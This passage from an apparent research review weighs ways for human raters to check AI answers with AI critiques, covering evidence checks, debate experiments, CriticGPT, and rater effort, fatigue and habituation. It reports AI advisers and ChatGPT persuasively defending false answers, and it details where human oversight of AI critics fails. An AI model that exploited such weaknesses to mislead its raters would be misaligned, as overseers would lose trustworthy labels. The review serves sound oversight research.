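Suppose that replacing an AI's explanation with evidence raises accuracy by *g* points on items where the AI is wrong and lowers it by *l* points on items where the AI is right. If the AI is wrong on a share *w* of items, average accuracy changes by *wg* − (1 − *w*)*l*, which is zero when *w* = *l*/(*l* + *g*). In the experiment by Si and colleagues, *g* is 19 and *l* is 8, so the break-even error rate is 8/27, or about 30%.

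The same calculation gives similar answers for the other studies. Some inputs are approximate, because they come from the published averages.

| Evidence that replaced the explanation | Time per item | Correct, AI right | Correct, AI wrong | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations (Jain and colleagues) | Minutes not stated | 86% to 79% | 45% to 64% | 26% |
| Ten paragraphs (Si and colleagues) | 1.01 to 2.53 minutes | 87% to 79% | 35% to 54% | 30% |
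| Three paragraphs (Irons and colleagues) | 25 to 33 seconds | 98% to 84% | 40% to 81% | 26% |
| Full article (Irons and colleagues) | 25 to 46 seconds | 98% to 91% | 40% to 74% | 18% |

If a critic is wrong on one item in ten, replacing its explanation with evidence would lower average accuracy in all four cases. On Si and colleagues' figures, accuracy would fall from about 82% to 77%, and each judgment would take two and a half times as long. If the critic is wrong on four items in ten, as the AI fact-checker was on the sentences that Jain and colleagues selected, evidence would raise average accuracy in all four cases. Evidence checks therefore look best suited to items where the critic is unreliable.

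The calculation treats all mistakes alike, but mistakes from misreading a source should vary more between raters than mistakes copied from a shared explanation. If a developer collects several labels per item, evidence may therefore be worthwhile at a lower error rate than the table gives.

Si and colleagues also tried showing ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. When the ordinary explanation was wrong, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56%, about the same level as with the Wikipedia paragraphs. But when the ordinary explanation was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. By the same formula, the two-sided version would match the ordinary explanation's overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on about 40% of claims.

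The participants' comments help explain the loss. Most often they chose the side that seemed more convincing, and ChatGPT could argue well for a falsehood. To defend a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it claimed he ranked third in career wins, when he was fifth. In about a quarter of their comments, participants said that the two sides had reached the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for its assigned side. That made the choice easy, but a critic that argues well for either side would not give them this clue.

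### Adding evidence to a verdict

A developer could also keep the critique and show the evidence next to it, but this seems to work less well than showing the evidence alone. In another group tested by Si and colleagues, people saw both the explanation and the Wikipedia paragraphs. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, which was 1.7 minutes longer than with the explanation alone and slightly longer than with the paragraphs alone. When ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 35% for the explanation alone and 54% for the paragraphs alone. With only 16 people in each group, neither difference was clearly established.

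Source links add less time, mainly because people rarely open them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. Adding three links to an answer that already included an explanation lengthened the task by 13 seconds when the AI was right and 23 seconds when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the links raised people's accuracy from 17% to 23%.

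Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. They spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.08 when they did not. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 37% of the time if they had opened a link and 24% if they had not, though people who choose to check may be more careful anyway. Because links were so often left unopened, the 13 seconds they added on average is a poor estimate of how long checking evidence takes. A developer who requires every rater to open a source should expect an extra minute or so per item.

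People look at evidence more often when it is part of the task screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two documents that opened in the same window. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants had up to five minutes per claim but spent less than four on average, since the whole study took an average of 30 minutes.

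The AI's explanation reduced this checking. Among people who saw only its verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also saw an explanation. But people accepted the AI's wrong verdicts 36% of the time overall, with no significant difference among the three groups. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without them.

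Highlighting the evidence in an AI's argument can make people miss more of its errors. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link each step of an AI's reasoning to facts in the question. With highlights, 63 students judged answers in an average of 47 seconds instead of 62. They recognized 84% of the correct answers instead of 79%, but caught only 55% of the wrong ones instead of 72%. The highlights probably made the reasoning look better supported than it was. A critique that quotes the answer under review could have the same effect, because the quotation can be accurate even when the critique's conclusion is wrong.

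### Do these costs carry over to comparisons?

Evidence can also save time when the alternative is a long unaided search. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students reviewed scientific papers either alone, with an AI report that linked its findings to evidence, or with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Reviews took an average of 95.6 minutes alone, 33.7 with Codex and 24.8 with the evidence-linked report. Students also found the most problems in the papers when they used that report. The comparison with Codex comes closest to testing evidence against ordinary AI help, but the two systems also differed in ways other than how they presented evidence.

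Similarly, in the Python comparison described earlier, a careful rater may already look up commonpath in the manual, so a link to the right entry would save time. A rater who would otherwise just accept the critique would take longer. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long it takes to check claims in a full article. Its 22 participants had several checking tools and reached an average of six verdicts in 24 minutes, or about four minutes each, including time spent choosing claims.

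Two long answers can contain many claims, and a developer probably can't have raters spend four minutes on each. Raters would have to check only the claims that could change their choice. A critique could help raters find these claims, but it could also steer them away from problems it misses.

A quotation also can't settle every judgment. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had an AI split difficult questions into smaller ones and asked people to answer the ones it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search and by 25 points on questions about long texts. It didn't improve detection of deceptive AI behavior, because the smaller questions covered the surface topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and not whether the AI in the conversation was acting suspiciously. Raters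 who compare answers for tone, honesty or helpfulness could likewise spend minutes of an evidence check on facts that don't decide which answer is better.

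## Do two competing critiques repay the extra reading?

Two opposed critiques can make raters more accurate than one, at least when the critic is often wrong and raters can't check the source themselves. The experiments that found this kept either the amount of text or the time roughly equal, so people had little extra to read. They are much weaker evidence for adding a second critique of the same length.

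### What one critique adds

OpenAI tested single-sided critiques first. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to criticize summaries of stories and articles. Raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight AI critiques that they could accept with a click. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

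The people who wrote those summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted raters to be valid, compared with 73% from unassisted raters. But assisted raters submitted more critiques, and the averages imply that valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Saunders and colleagues recorded rater time and found that AI critiques did not appreciably slow raters down. Each additional critique a rater submitted was associated with about one more minute of work. Assisted raters found many more planted flaws and submitted roughly half a critique more per misleading summary, which would have taken perhaps 30 extra seconds.

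Listing flaws differs from choosing the better of two answers, though. Saunders and colleagues had tried comparisons first, scoring single raters against the combined verdict of five unaided raters. Critiques made the comparisons faster. Human-written critiques also made them significantly more accurate, but the gain from AI critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. A clear result would have taken a huge amount of rating time, so the team dropped the test. The scoring also disadvantaged the AI critic, because a rater who spotted a real flaw with its help would count as wrong if the unaided raters had missed it.

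CriticGPT, the 2024 successor, reviewed code. To train it, contractors hid subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers, described each bug, and ranked critiques of the altered code. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. When CriticGPT reviews an answer, a search procedure generates many critiques and picks the one with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it flags. A bigger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more invented problems and nitpicks.

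McAleese and colleagues also had contractors edit CriticGPT's draft critiques. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone, and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. The main results don't report this group's time separately, so they don't show whether the draft saved any of the roughly 50 minutes a review took. McAleese and colleagues also don't know which balance of caught and invented bugs would produce the best training labels. To find out, they would have to collect a separate set of labels for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

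### What changes with a second critique

An opposing critique gives raters more to read and a contradiction to resolve, but it also weakens the first critique's influence on them. That helps when the first critique is false, like the crash report in the Python example, but hurts when it is true, which is probably why Si and colleagues' two-sided explanations lowered accuracy when the ordinary explanation was right.

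Researchers call this arrangement "debate". Two people or AI models argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Debate should help if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

### Debates with human judges

Early experiments found no benefit from giving judges competing arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked 16 judges to choose between two answers to questions about long stories. Hired writers had argued for each answer, rebutted the opposing argument and picked out supporting excerpts. Judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could look at the story. They were right 74.8% of the time with the excerpts alone and 72.2% when they also had the arguments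 and rebuttals, but the difference was not significant. An earlier experiment without rebuttals had also found no benefit.

The excerpts alone were in effect an evidence check, with quotations and no verdict. Adding arguments did not help, which fits Jain and colleagues' finding that quotations worked best without the AI's reasoning.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection of stories but hid them from the judge, who saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The lone adviser could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so both formats had the same limit on text per round. Judges decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round.

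In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with one adviser (p = 0.04). Judges also ended debates sooner, after 2.7 rounds on average instead of 4.0. The total text was only about 11% shorter, though, because debaters wrote more in each round. When Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% of the length, they are comparing the number of rounds.

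When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. GPT-4 quoted little and often repeated itself. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges did better when a lone GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Today's models are far stronger, so this result is a weak guide to current critics.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear gain with AI debaters on the same kind of task. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% with no help. The study used GPT-4 Turbo and kept the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. A program marked which quotations really appeared in the story. Both formats had a limit of 900 words, with 150 per argument for debaters and 300 for the lone adviser. Letting judges question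 the debaters did not change accuracy, so a developer could skip this step to save time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people who already had opinions about COVID-19, half mainstream and half skeptical, to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued one side or both over three rounds, and judges couldn't open the sources it cited. Final accuracy was 70.1% when it argued both sides and 60.0% when it argued one. The gain was large among people with mainstream views (71% versus 56%) and not significant among skeptics (69% versus 64%).

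Part of that gain may come from differences between the judges. All of them worked with the lone adviser first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 for the debates, partly for thoughtful engagement. The debate judges were therefore more practiced and probably more careful. Their first answers were only slightly better (63.2% against 61.4%), and allowing for that difference reduces the gain from 10 points to about 8.

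| Experiment | What judges could see of the source | Two sides | Compared with | Time or text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Excerpts, plus the story for up to 5 minutes | 72% | 75%, excerpts only | Same time limit |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations | 84% | 74%, one adviser | About 11% less text |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Quotations | 78% | 80%, one adviser | About 16% more text |
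| Khan and colleagues | Checked quotations | 88% | 78%, one adviser | Same word limit |
| Rahman and colleagues | Quotations and citations in the arguments | 70% | 60%, one adviser | About 11 minutes each |

All three gains came from judges who knew much less than the debaters and couldn't catch up by reading the source. Parrish and colleagues' judges could partly catch up, and the arguments didn't help them. Raters who compare two AI answers could be in either position. A programmer who can run both functions has little need for a debate about them, while someone judging a legal memo without the case file is much more like the judges who benefited.

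### How wrong must the critic be?

Rahman and colleagues compared debate with a lone adviser that was wrong half the time, but a developer would be unlikely to use a critic that bad. Their results can be used to estimate how debate would compare with a better adviser. Judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. With an adviser that was wrong on about 30% of claims, judges would be right about 70% of the time, the same as with debate. With one that was wrong on only 10%, they would be right about 79% of the time, nine points more than with debate.

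A rougher version of the same calculation for Michael and colleagues' human debaters gives a break-even point near 14%. Dishonest advisers fooled judges 40% of the time, and the overall average implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with honest ones. Both estimates assume that judges wouldn't trust a more reliable adviser more, though they probably would. The estimates are still similar to the 18% to 30% range for replacing an explanation with evidence, so competing critiques also look best suited to items where the critic is unreliable.

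The COVID experiment also bears on cognitive-forcing steps, because every judge gave a first answer before hearing any argument. Answering first offered limited protection, since judges gave up a right first answer in about half of the sessions where a lone adviser argued against it. Having a second adviser argue the other side seems to have helped more. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

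### Accuracy per added minute

Few of these studies report both accuracy and the time raters spent. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments in over 1,000 hours, an average of at least nine minutes each, but that average combines all the formats.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) timed each stage of a related method. They wanted to know whether judging a critique is easier than judging the original answer, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still. In one condition, people answered exam questions after reading two AI answers. In another, they also read two AI critiques of those answers. These conditions resemble a comparison task with and without a pair of critiques, except that the critiques were not assigned opposite sides and could agree.

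The table gives the effect of adding the two critiques for a smaller and a larger AI model, and the figures from the COVID debates.

| Change | Accuracy, points | Minutes | Points per added minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate instead of one adviser (Rahman and colleagues) | +10.1 | About 0 | No added time |
| Debate after a first answer alone (Rahman and colleagues) | +6.9 | +11 | 0.6 |
| Two critiques, mathematics, smaller model (Wen and colleagues) | +3.1 | +1.0 | 3.2 |
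| Two critiques, mathematics, larger model | +1.6 | −4.1 | Time saved |
| Two critiques, English, smaller model | +7.8 | +0.6 | 13 |
| Two critiques, English, larger model | −3.1 | −1.1 | Accuracy lost |

The rates from Wen and colleagues are too unstable to use for planning. Each set seems to have had 64 questions, so the four changes in accuracy amount to two, one and five more right answers, and two fewer. The timings also look unreliable, because several averages exceed the nominal limit of 20 minutes a question. The safest reading is that two critiques added little or no time to a task that already took about 20 minutes, and improved accuracy only slightly, if at all. Having people also read critiques of the critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four cases.

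Wen and colleagues got more striking results when people wrote both the answers and the critiques. On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for people answering alone to 83% for those who read two earlier answers and 91% for those who also read two critiques, with no real change in time per person. But time per person excludes the work of the people who wrote the earlier material. When total effort was held roughly equal, the critiques added between zero and four points across five tasks, compared with a majority vote among people who had read two answers. An AI could write the earlier material without using rater time, but its critiques would have to be as useful as a person's.

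Whether debate is worth the time depends on what raters would otherwise do. Seven points is a small gain for eleven minutes of work if a developer's raters would otherwise answer alone in a minute or two, but switching to debate adds almost no rater time if they already spend eleven minutes questioning one adviser.

### Would raters read both sides?

A second critique is no safeguard if raters disengage from it, as Jain and colleagues suspected some did with their long two-sided display.

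The debate experiments contain some evidence on attention, because the researchers looked for the causes of wrong judgments. Inattention contributed to 25% of the mistakes in Khan and colleagues' debates and 11% of those in sessions with one adviser. Judges made fewer mistakes in debates, however, so inattention contributed to mistakes in about 3% of all debates and 2.4% of all sessions with an adviser. The same calculation for Michael and colleagues' human debaters gives about 6% and 5%. So following two sides of an argument didn't make judges much more careless. Of the 16 judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 75% found debates easier to judge than a lone adviser, and only one or so found them harder.

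Doubling the reading could still discourage people. Text length was about equal in these comparisons, so they tested only whether a contradiction puts people off. The judges were also selected more carefully than usual. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of 30 after a training phase, and Rahman and colleagues chose 68 from 650 candidates. A contract rater on the two-hundredth comparison of the week may well read only one of the critiques, and would then be anchored much as if there had been only one.

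Shortening the critiques is the obvious way to reduce reading time, and it does not seem to lower accuracy. In one pilot, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. A debate has six arguments, so the shorter version totals about 570 words instead of 1,950 and takes nearly six minutes less to read at 240 words a minute. Accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in all their experiments with non-interactive GPT-4 debates, including both lengths. Judges may not like the shorter arguments, since 56% of those surveyed said that longer ones were easier to judge.

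Cutting rounds is riskier. A quarter of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human debates involved a judge who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Making judges wait for a rebuttal would prevent some of these mistakes but use up part of the time debate saves. In Parrish and colleagues' pilot, the better judges took a median of 73 seconds on the first round and another 56 on the rebuttals, though some of these judges saw only excerpts.

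Training may reduce the need for a rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a one-round test in which two models argued opposite sides without replying to each other. Some models had trained against an opponent and others as lone advisers, but the judge saw the same format in both cases. In the second half of training, nearly every version of the debate-trained models led to more accurate verdicts. The judges were AI models, so human raters might not benefit as much, but the result supports Jain and colleagues' suggestion that a model trained to argue both sides would have helped more than theirs did.

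The case for showing raters two competing critiques also grows stronger as critics become more persuasive, even if their error rate stays the same. When Khan and colleagues made a lone adviser more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate, because the adviser improved most at defending wrong answers. Making debaters more persuasive had the opposite effect. Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern with human judges. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates, but lowered it from 80% to 74% with a single adviser.

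Much of the benefit may come from the quotations. In Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% of judges said they relied mostly on quotations to decide, and AI judges were considerably more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Parrish and colleagues' judges also did at least as well without the arguments. A pair of competing critiques might therefore need hardly any argument, which would reduce reading time. On the Python task, the rater would see the line that supposedly crashes, the earlier line that prevents the crash, and a sentence from each side on why its line matters.

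## Do raters tire of the extra step or find ways round it?

Many of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour, but a paid rater may meet the same safeguard hundreds of times a week. Three processes could weaken it. Fatigue is a fall in attention during a session, which should affect every part of the task and ease after a break. Habituation is narrower. People stop reading a prompt because they have seen it so often, even when they are rested. Effort avoidance can begin on the first item, when a rater notices that one answer takes less work than another and starts to favor it.

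Developers need to tell fatigue, effort avoidance and habituation apart. Shorter shifts might reduce fatigue, but they wouldn't help if the rating form makes disagreeing with the critic more work than agreeing. The evidence is strongest for effort avoidance, which can show up within ten minutes. It is mixed for fatigue, and thin and indirect for habituation.

### When is checking worth the effort?

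In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that over-reliance is a choice people make by weighing the effort of solving a task or checking the AI's answer against just accepting the answer, which takes almost no effort but is sometimes a mistake. If so, people should check more when checking gets easier or when a right answer is worth more to them.

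All five studies tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one of them. The AI was usually wrong on a fifth of the mazes. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance. These mazes took the most work to solve alone, so the path saved the most effort there.

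The form of the explanation also mattered. Participants who got the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") over-relied more than those who saw it highlighted, and about as much as those who saw no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer in that version, but only 15 people saw it.

In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They over-relied less when the bonus was 50 cents. The highlighted path seems to have had more than twice the effect of the larger bonus on the researchers' statistical scale. In the last study, 76 people put a higher money value on the explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

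A rough rule follows from this account. Suppose the AI is wrong on a share *w* of items, a right answer earns the rater a bonus *b*, and checking takes time worth *c*. If checking always catches the error, it is worthwhile when *wb* is greater than *c*. In the bonus study the AI was wrong on roughly a quarter of the mazes, so checking was worth about 12.5 cents a maze at the higher bonus and a quarter of a cent at the lower one. At the studies' usual rate of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts equal the pay for about 38 seconds and less than one second of work, respectively.

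By the same rule, raters have less reason to check a more accurate critic. If the critic is wrong on 5% of items instead of 25%, the bonus has to be five times as large to justify the same check. And if nobody verifies the labels, a rater gains nothing from checking except the satisfaction of doing the job properly.

The rule also suggests how raters could get round a cognitive-forcing step. A rater who has to answer first can click either answer at random, wait for the critique and copy it. A developer could check for this by comparing the accuracy of raters' first answers with that of people who never see a critique.

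Errors are easier to spot in the mazes than in most rating tasks, because a path through a wall is obviously wrong once seen, while a false critique can still look plausible after a minute's checking. The sessions also lasted only about 20 minutes, so they show how people respond to effort and reward when a task is new.

### Extra work for disagreeing

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested what happens when only one of two verdicts brings extra work. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, along with figures that an AI had supposedly taken from them for a given year and type of emission. Participants marked each figure right or wrong. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

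Each participant checked ten tables. The same three always came first, and the results come from the other seven, where the AI was wrong on four and right on three. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure wrong, while the other half only had to mark it.

People who had to supply the correct figure marked fewer of the AI's figures as wrong. They missed more of its errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the raw comparison, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028), but did not change in a regression that adjusted for differences between participants.

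The requirement changed the kind of mistake people made without making them less accurate overall. Effort avoidance explains the missed errors, since accepting a figure saved participants from having to find another. Wrongful rejections may also have dropped because someone who doubted a figure and looked for the right one could discover that the AI had been correct, which made the requirement work a little like an evidence check.

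Even if raters are equally accurate, a developer who relies on majority votes may be worse off. Raters who miss the AI's errors make the same mistakes as each other, so a vote is less likely to correct them, while wrongful rejections probably vary more between raters.

An extra step required only when raters disagree with the critic encourages them to agree. In the Python comparison, a developer might ask raters to write two sentences whenever they reject the critic's report of a crash, since a rejection is more surprising, but let them accept it with one click. Raters would then save time by following the critic, even when it is wrong.

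Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another supply the corrections. A developer could also ask for a written reason whether the rater accepts or rejects the critique. If, for illustration, a reason takes 40 seconds to write and raters accept 80% of critiques, asking only those who disagree adds an average of 8 seconds an item, and asking everyone adds 40. Asking for a reason on a random fifth of items, after the rater has given a verdict, would also add an average of 8 seconds, and neither verdict would be quicker to give than the other.

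Some errors got through for reasons that had little to do with effort. Participants caught 82% of the numbers the AI had garbled and about 77% of those it had taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of the errors that broke a rule for what counted as a valid figure, although the rules were on the screen. In one table, only someone who knew the accounting conventions could tell that the AI's figure was correct, and 21% of participants got it right. More effort may not help much on items like these when people lack the relevant knowledge.

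A bonus did not help either. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this half was no more accurate than the rest. For someone with an average chance of winning, the offer was worth 7.5 pence across ten tables, or less than a penny a table. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 50 cents for each right answer, so the size of the reward could explain why the two results differ. It can't explain everything, though, because Jain and colleagues offered a much larger bonus and it also failed to raise overall accuracy. Beck and colleagues think their participants may already have been doing their best.

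Attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than demographic traits. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Only 1,230 participants had completed the attitude survey, which was given a week before the task. The others performed much like those favorable to AI, which suggests that an ordinary pool of online workers tends to accept the AI's answers. Recruiting some skeptics would add no time per item, but the experiment didn't test whether a mixed pool produces better combined labels.

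The study also includes a small test of whether people stop checking after a run of good suggestions. The AI was right on all three opening tables for half the participants and wrong on all three for the rest. This had no clear effect on the next seven tables. Three tables may be too few to make anyone complacent, but people at least didn't form a fixed opinion of the AI in the first few minutes.

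Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, but this doesn't show that they got tired. The opening tables were the same for everyone and may have taken longer, and the software didn't record the order of the others. People also get faster as they learn a task. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) set aside roughly the first 25 tweets as an early phase, because labeling times dropped at the start of a session. Participants in the emissions study finished all ten tables in about nine minutes, so they may never have got past that phase. Beck and colleagues note that having to supply corrections might burden people more in a longer task.

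### Does writing first make people lean on the AI later?

A safeguard might also affect the items that don't have it. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied 34 IBM employees writing training data for a customer-support AI. Each person answered eight questions about company policies, such as parental leave or hotel bookings, with a reference document of about 550 words and an AI-suggested answer to hand. Four of the eight suggestions were hallucinations, which sounded relevant but had no basis in the document.

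The researchers gave each person one of three safeguards, which appeared on half of that person's questions. One group wrote an answer before seeing the AI's. Another read the document first. A third saw highlights on the passages most similar to the AI's answer.

Answers were worse when the AI's suggestion was a hallucination, averaging 4.3 points for quality instead of 5.8. None of the safeguards significantly reduced that gap. Part of the gap may come from the questions, because everyone got the bad suggestions on the same four questions, which could have been harder.

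The safeguards also had little over-reliance to prevent. People used some of the AI's text in 92% of their answers when the suggestion was sound, but in only 13% (about 18 of 136) when it was a hallucination. The study detected no benefit from writing first, but with so few cases and only 34 people, it could have missed a useful one.

More worryingly, on questions without the safeguards, people in the write-first group used the AI's text in 61% of their answers, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people who found writing first tiresome compensated by relying on the AI whenever they could. One participant commented that editing someone else's work is always easier than starting from scratch.

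If that explanation is right, a developer who adds a safeguard to some items could lower the quality of the others. But the evidence for it is weak, because the 61% and 42% come from different people, about 11 in each group, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). People used AI text in 52% of all answers, so the gap reflects low use in the highlighting group as much as high use in the write-first group. A better test would compare the write-first group with people who never had to write first.

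The study shows how people can complete a step without getting much protection from it. One participant's first answer said only that the information wasn't available. After seeing the AI's hallucinated reply, the participant reworded that reply and submitted it. The first answer may have been sincere, but a rater in a hurry could write the same thing just to meet the requirement. Other participants kept their own correct answer and added the AI's wrong one to it, even when the two conflicted.

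Raters can't produce such hybrids in a comparison task, because they have to choose A or B. Hybrids could still appear in the written reasons that some developers collect with each choice. Activity logs would not reveal all of this borrowing, since 45 of the 142 answers that used AI text came from people who hadn't clicked the button for copying it.

### What happens over hours, weeks and months?

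*Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, a 2024 study of a labeling tool, reports that people began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. Three other studies followed people for longer, but none involved advice from an AI.

The story comparisons in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* took each reader about five hours, spread over as much as a week. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear over about ten weeks. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analyzed millions of image descriptions, questions about images, and checks of those questions by workers on Amazon Mechanical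 Turk. Their accuracy figures cover workers who completed at least 100 tasks of a given kind, which took five to seven hours or more.

| Work | Period | Quality, start to end | Time per item, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing stories | Up to a week | Not measured | Stable |
| Labeling tweets | About ten weeks | Agreement 0.92 to 0.60 | About 20 seconds to under 9 |
| Describing images | Up to nine months | 97.9% to 96.6% correct | Not recorded |
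| Writing questions about images | Up to three months | 88.4% to 87.5% correct | Not recorded |
| Checking those questions | Up to three months | 88.1% to 89.0% correct | 4.5 seconds to 3.4 |

Agreement among the students, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, fell sharply, and two of the three gave longer and longer runs of the same label. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the runs as a sign of "autopilot". This result is the closest of these to habituation, since a rater who had stopped reading critiques and accepted every one would produce a similar pattern. But the students had no critiques or warnings to ignore, and a batch with more neutral tweets would also produce longer runs.

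The researchers found that scheduling predicted agreement best. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within the same minute, and 0.65 when more than a day passed between the first label and the last. The students' schedules diverged as deadlines and exams approached, and by the final batch the average gap was over 20 days.

Working at the same time may have kept the students' standards aligned. They may also have sat together and compared notes, although the procedure called for independent work. All three labeled the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, which would be unlikely if they were working separately. If they did confer, the early agreement was too high, and some of the later fall reflects students working alone rather than carelessly.

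Hata and colleagues provide the main evidence against a slow decline. Accuracy barely changed over months, even though the most active 1% of workers spent the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days describing images. Experienced workers completed about 32% more checks an hour, as the time per check fell from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds. Their writing became slightly more repetitive, and about 7% of those describing images and 2% of those writing questions relied on stock phrases that would fit almost any picture.

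This result may not hold for raters who see critiques. The workers could stop whenever they felt tired, so the figures describe people who chose to continue. The researchers tracked each worker's accuracy from the first task to the last, which would hide a decline that began every afternoon and disappeared by morning. They also judged accuracy by majority vote, which works well for a question such as whether a zebra has stripes, and the majority matched the researchers' own judgment 98% of the time. But if many raters gradually came to follow the same wrong critic, the majority answer would shift with them and measured accuracy would stay high.

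Hata and colleagues also randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a strict or a lenient standard for accepted work, and showed some of them their current score and the minimum. Accuracy was about 93% to 95% in every group, so the standard had little effect on it. But of the 267 workers who completed tasks under the strict, visible standard, 200 stopped working after their score fell below the minimum. A developer who enforces a safeguard by rejecting labels could likewise lose raters without making the remaining ones more careful.

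The same steadiness makes screening easier. A worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for a guess based on the average worker. For simple tasks, a short trial may therefore be more informative than months of monitoring. A five-item trial with a critic would be less informative if raters read every critique at first and stopped later.

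Timing logs are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. The story readers' individual median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds a pair, but leaving out the fastest reader changed the results no more than leaving out some of the slower ones. The readers also agreed with each other so little that a decline in care would have been hard to see in their choices. The students' speed was not clearly related to their agreement, since they sped up most before agreement began to fall most steeply. In the emissions study, people spent almost the same time on the AI's wrong figures as on its right ones (54 and 55 seconds). A rater who has stopped thinking about the critique may therefore have normal times.

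Full-time raters would encounter a safeguard far more often than anyone in the experiments did. At the earlier illustration's rate of 15 comparisons an hour, a rater would go through the step about 100 times in a seven-hour day and 500 times in a week. The participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment encountered each forcing step 13 times, and the IBM employees encountered theirs four times. The long-running studies are no substitute, because their participants had no critic to follow and could usually stop when they wanted to. A rater with a shift to finish or a quota to meet may have to continue while tired.

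## When is one careful label worth more than several quick ones?

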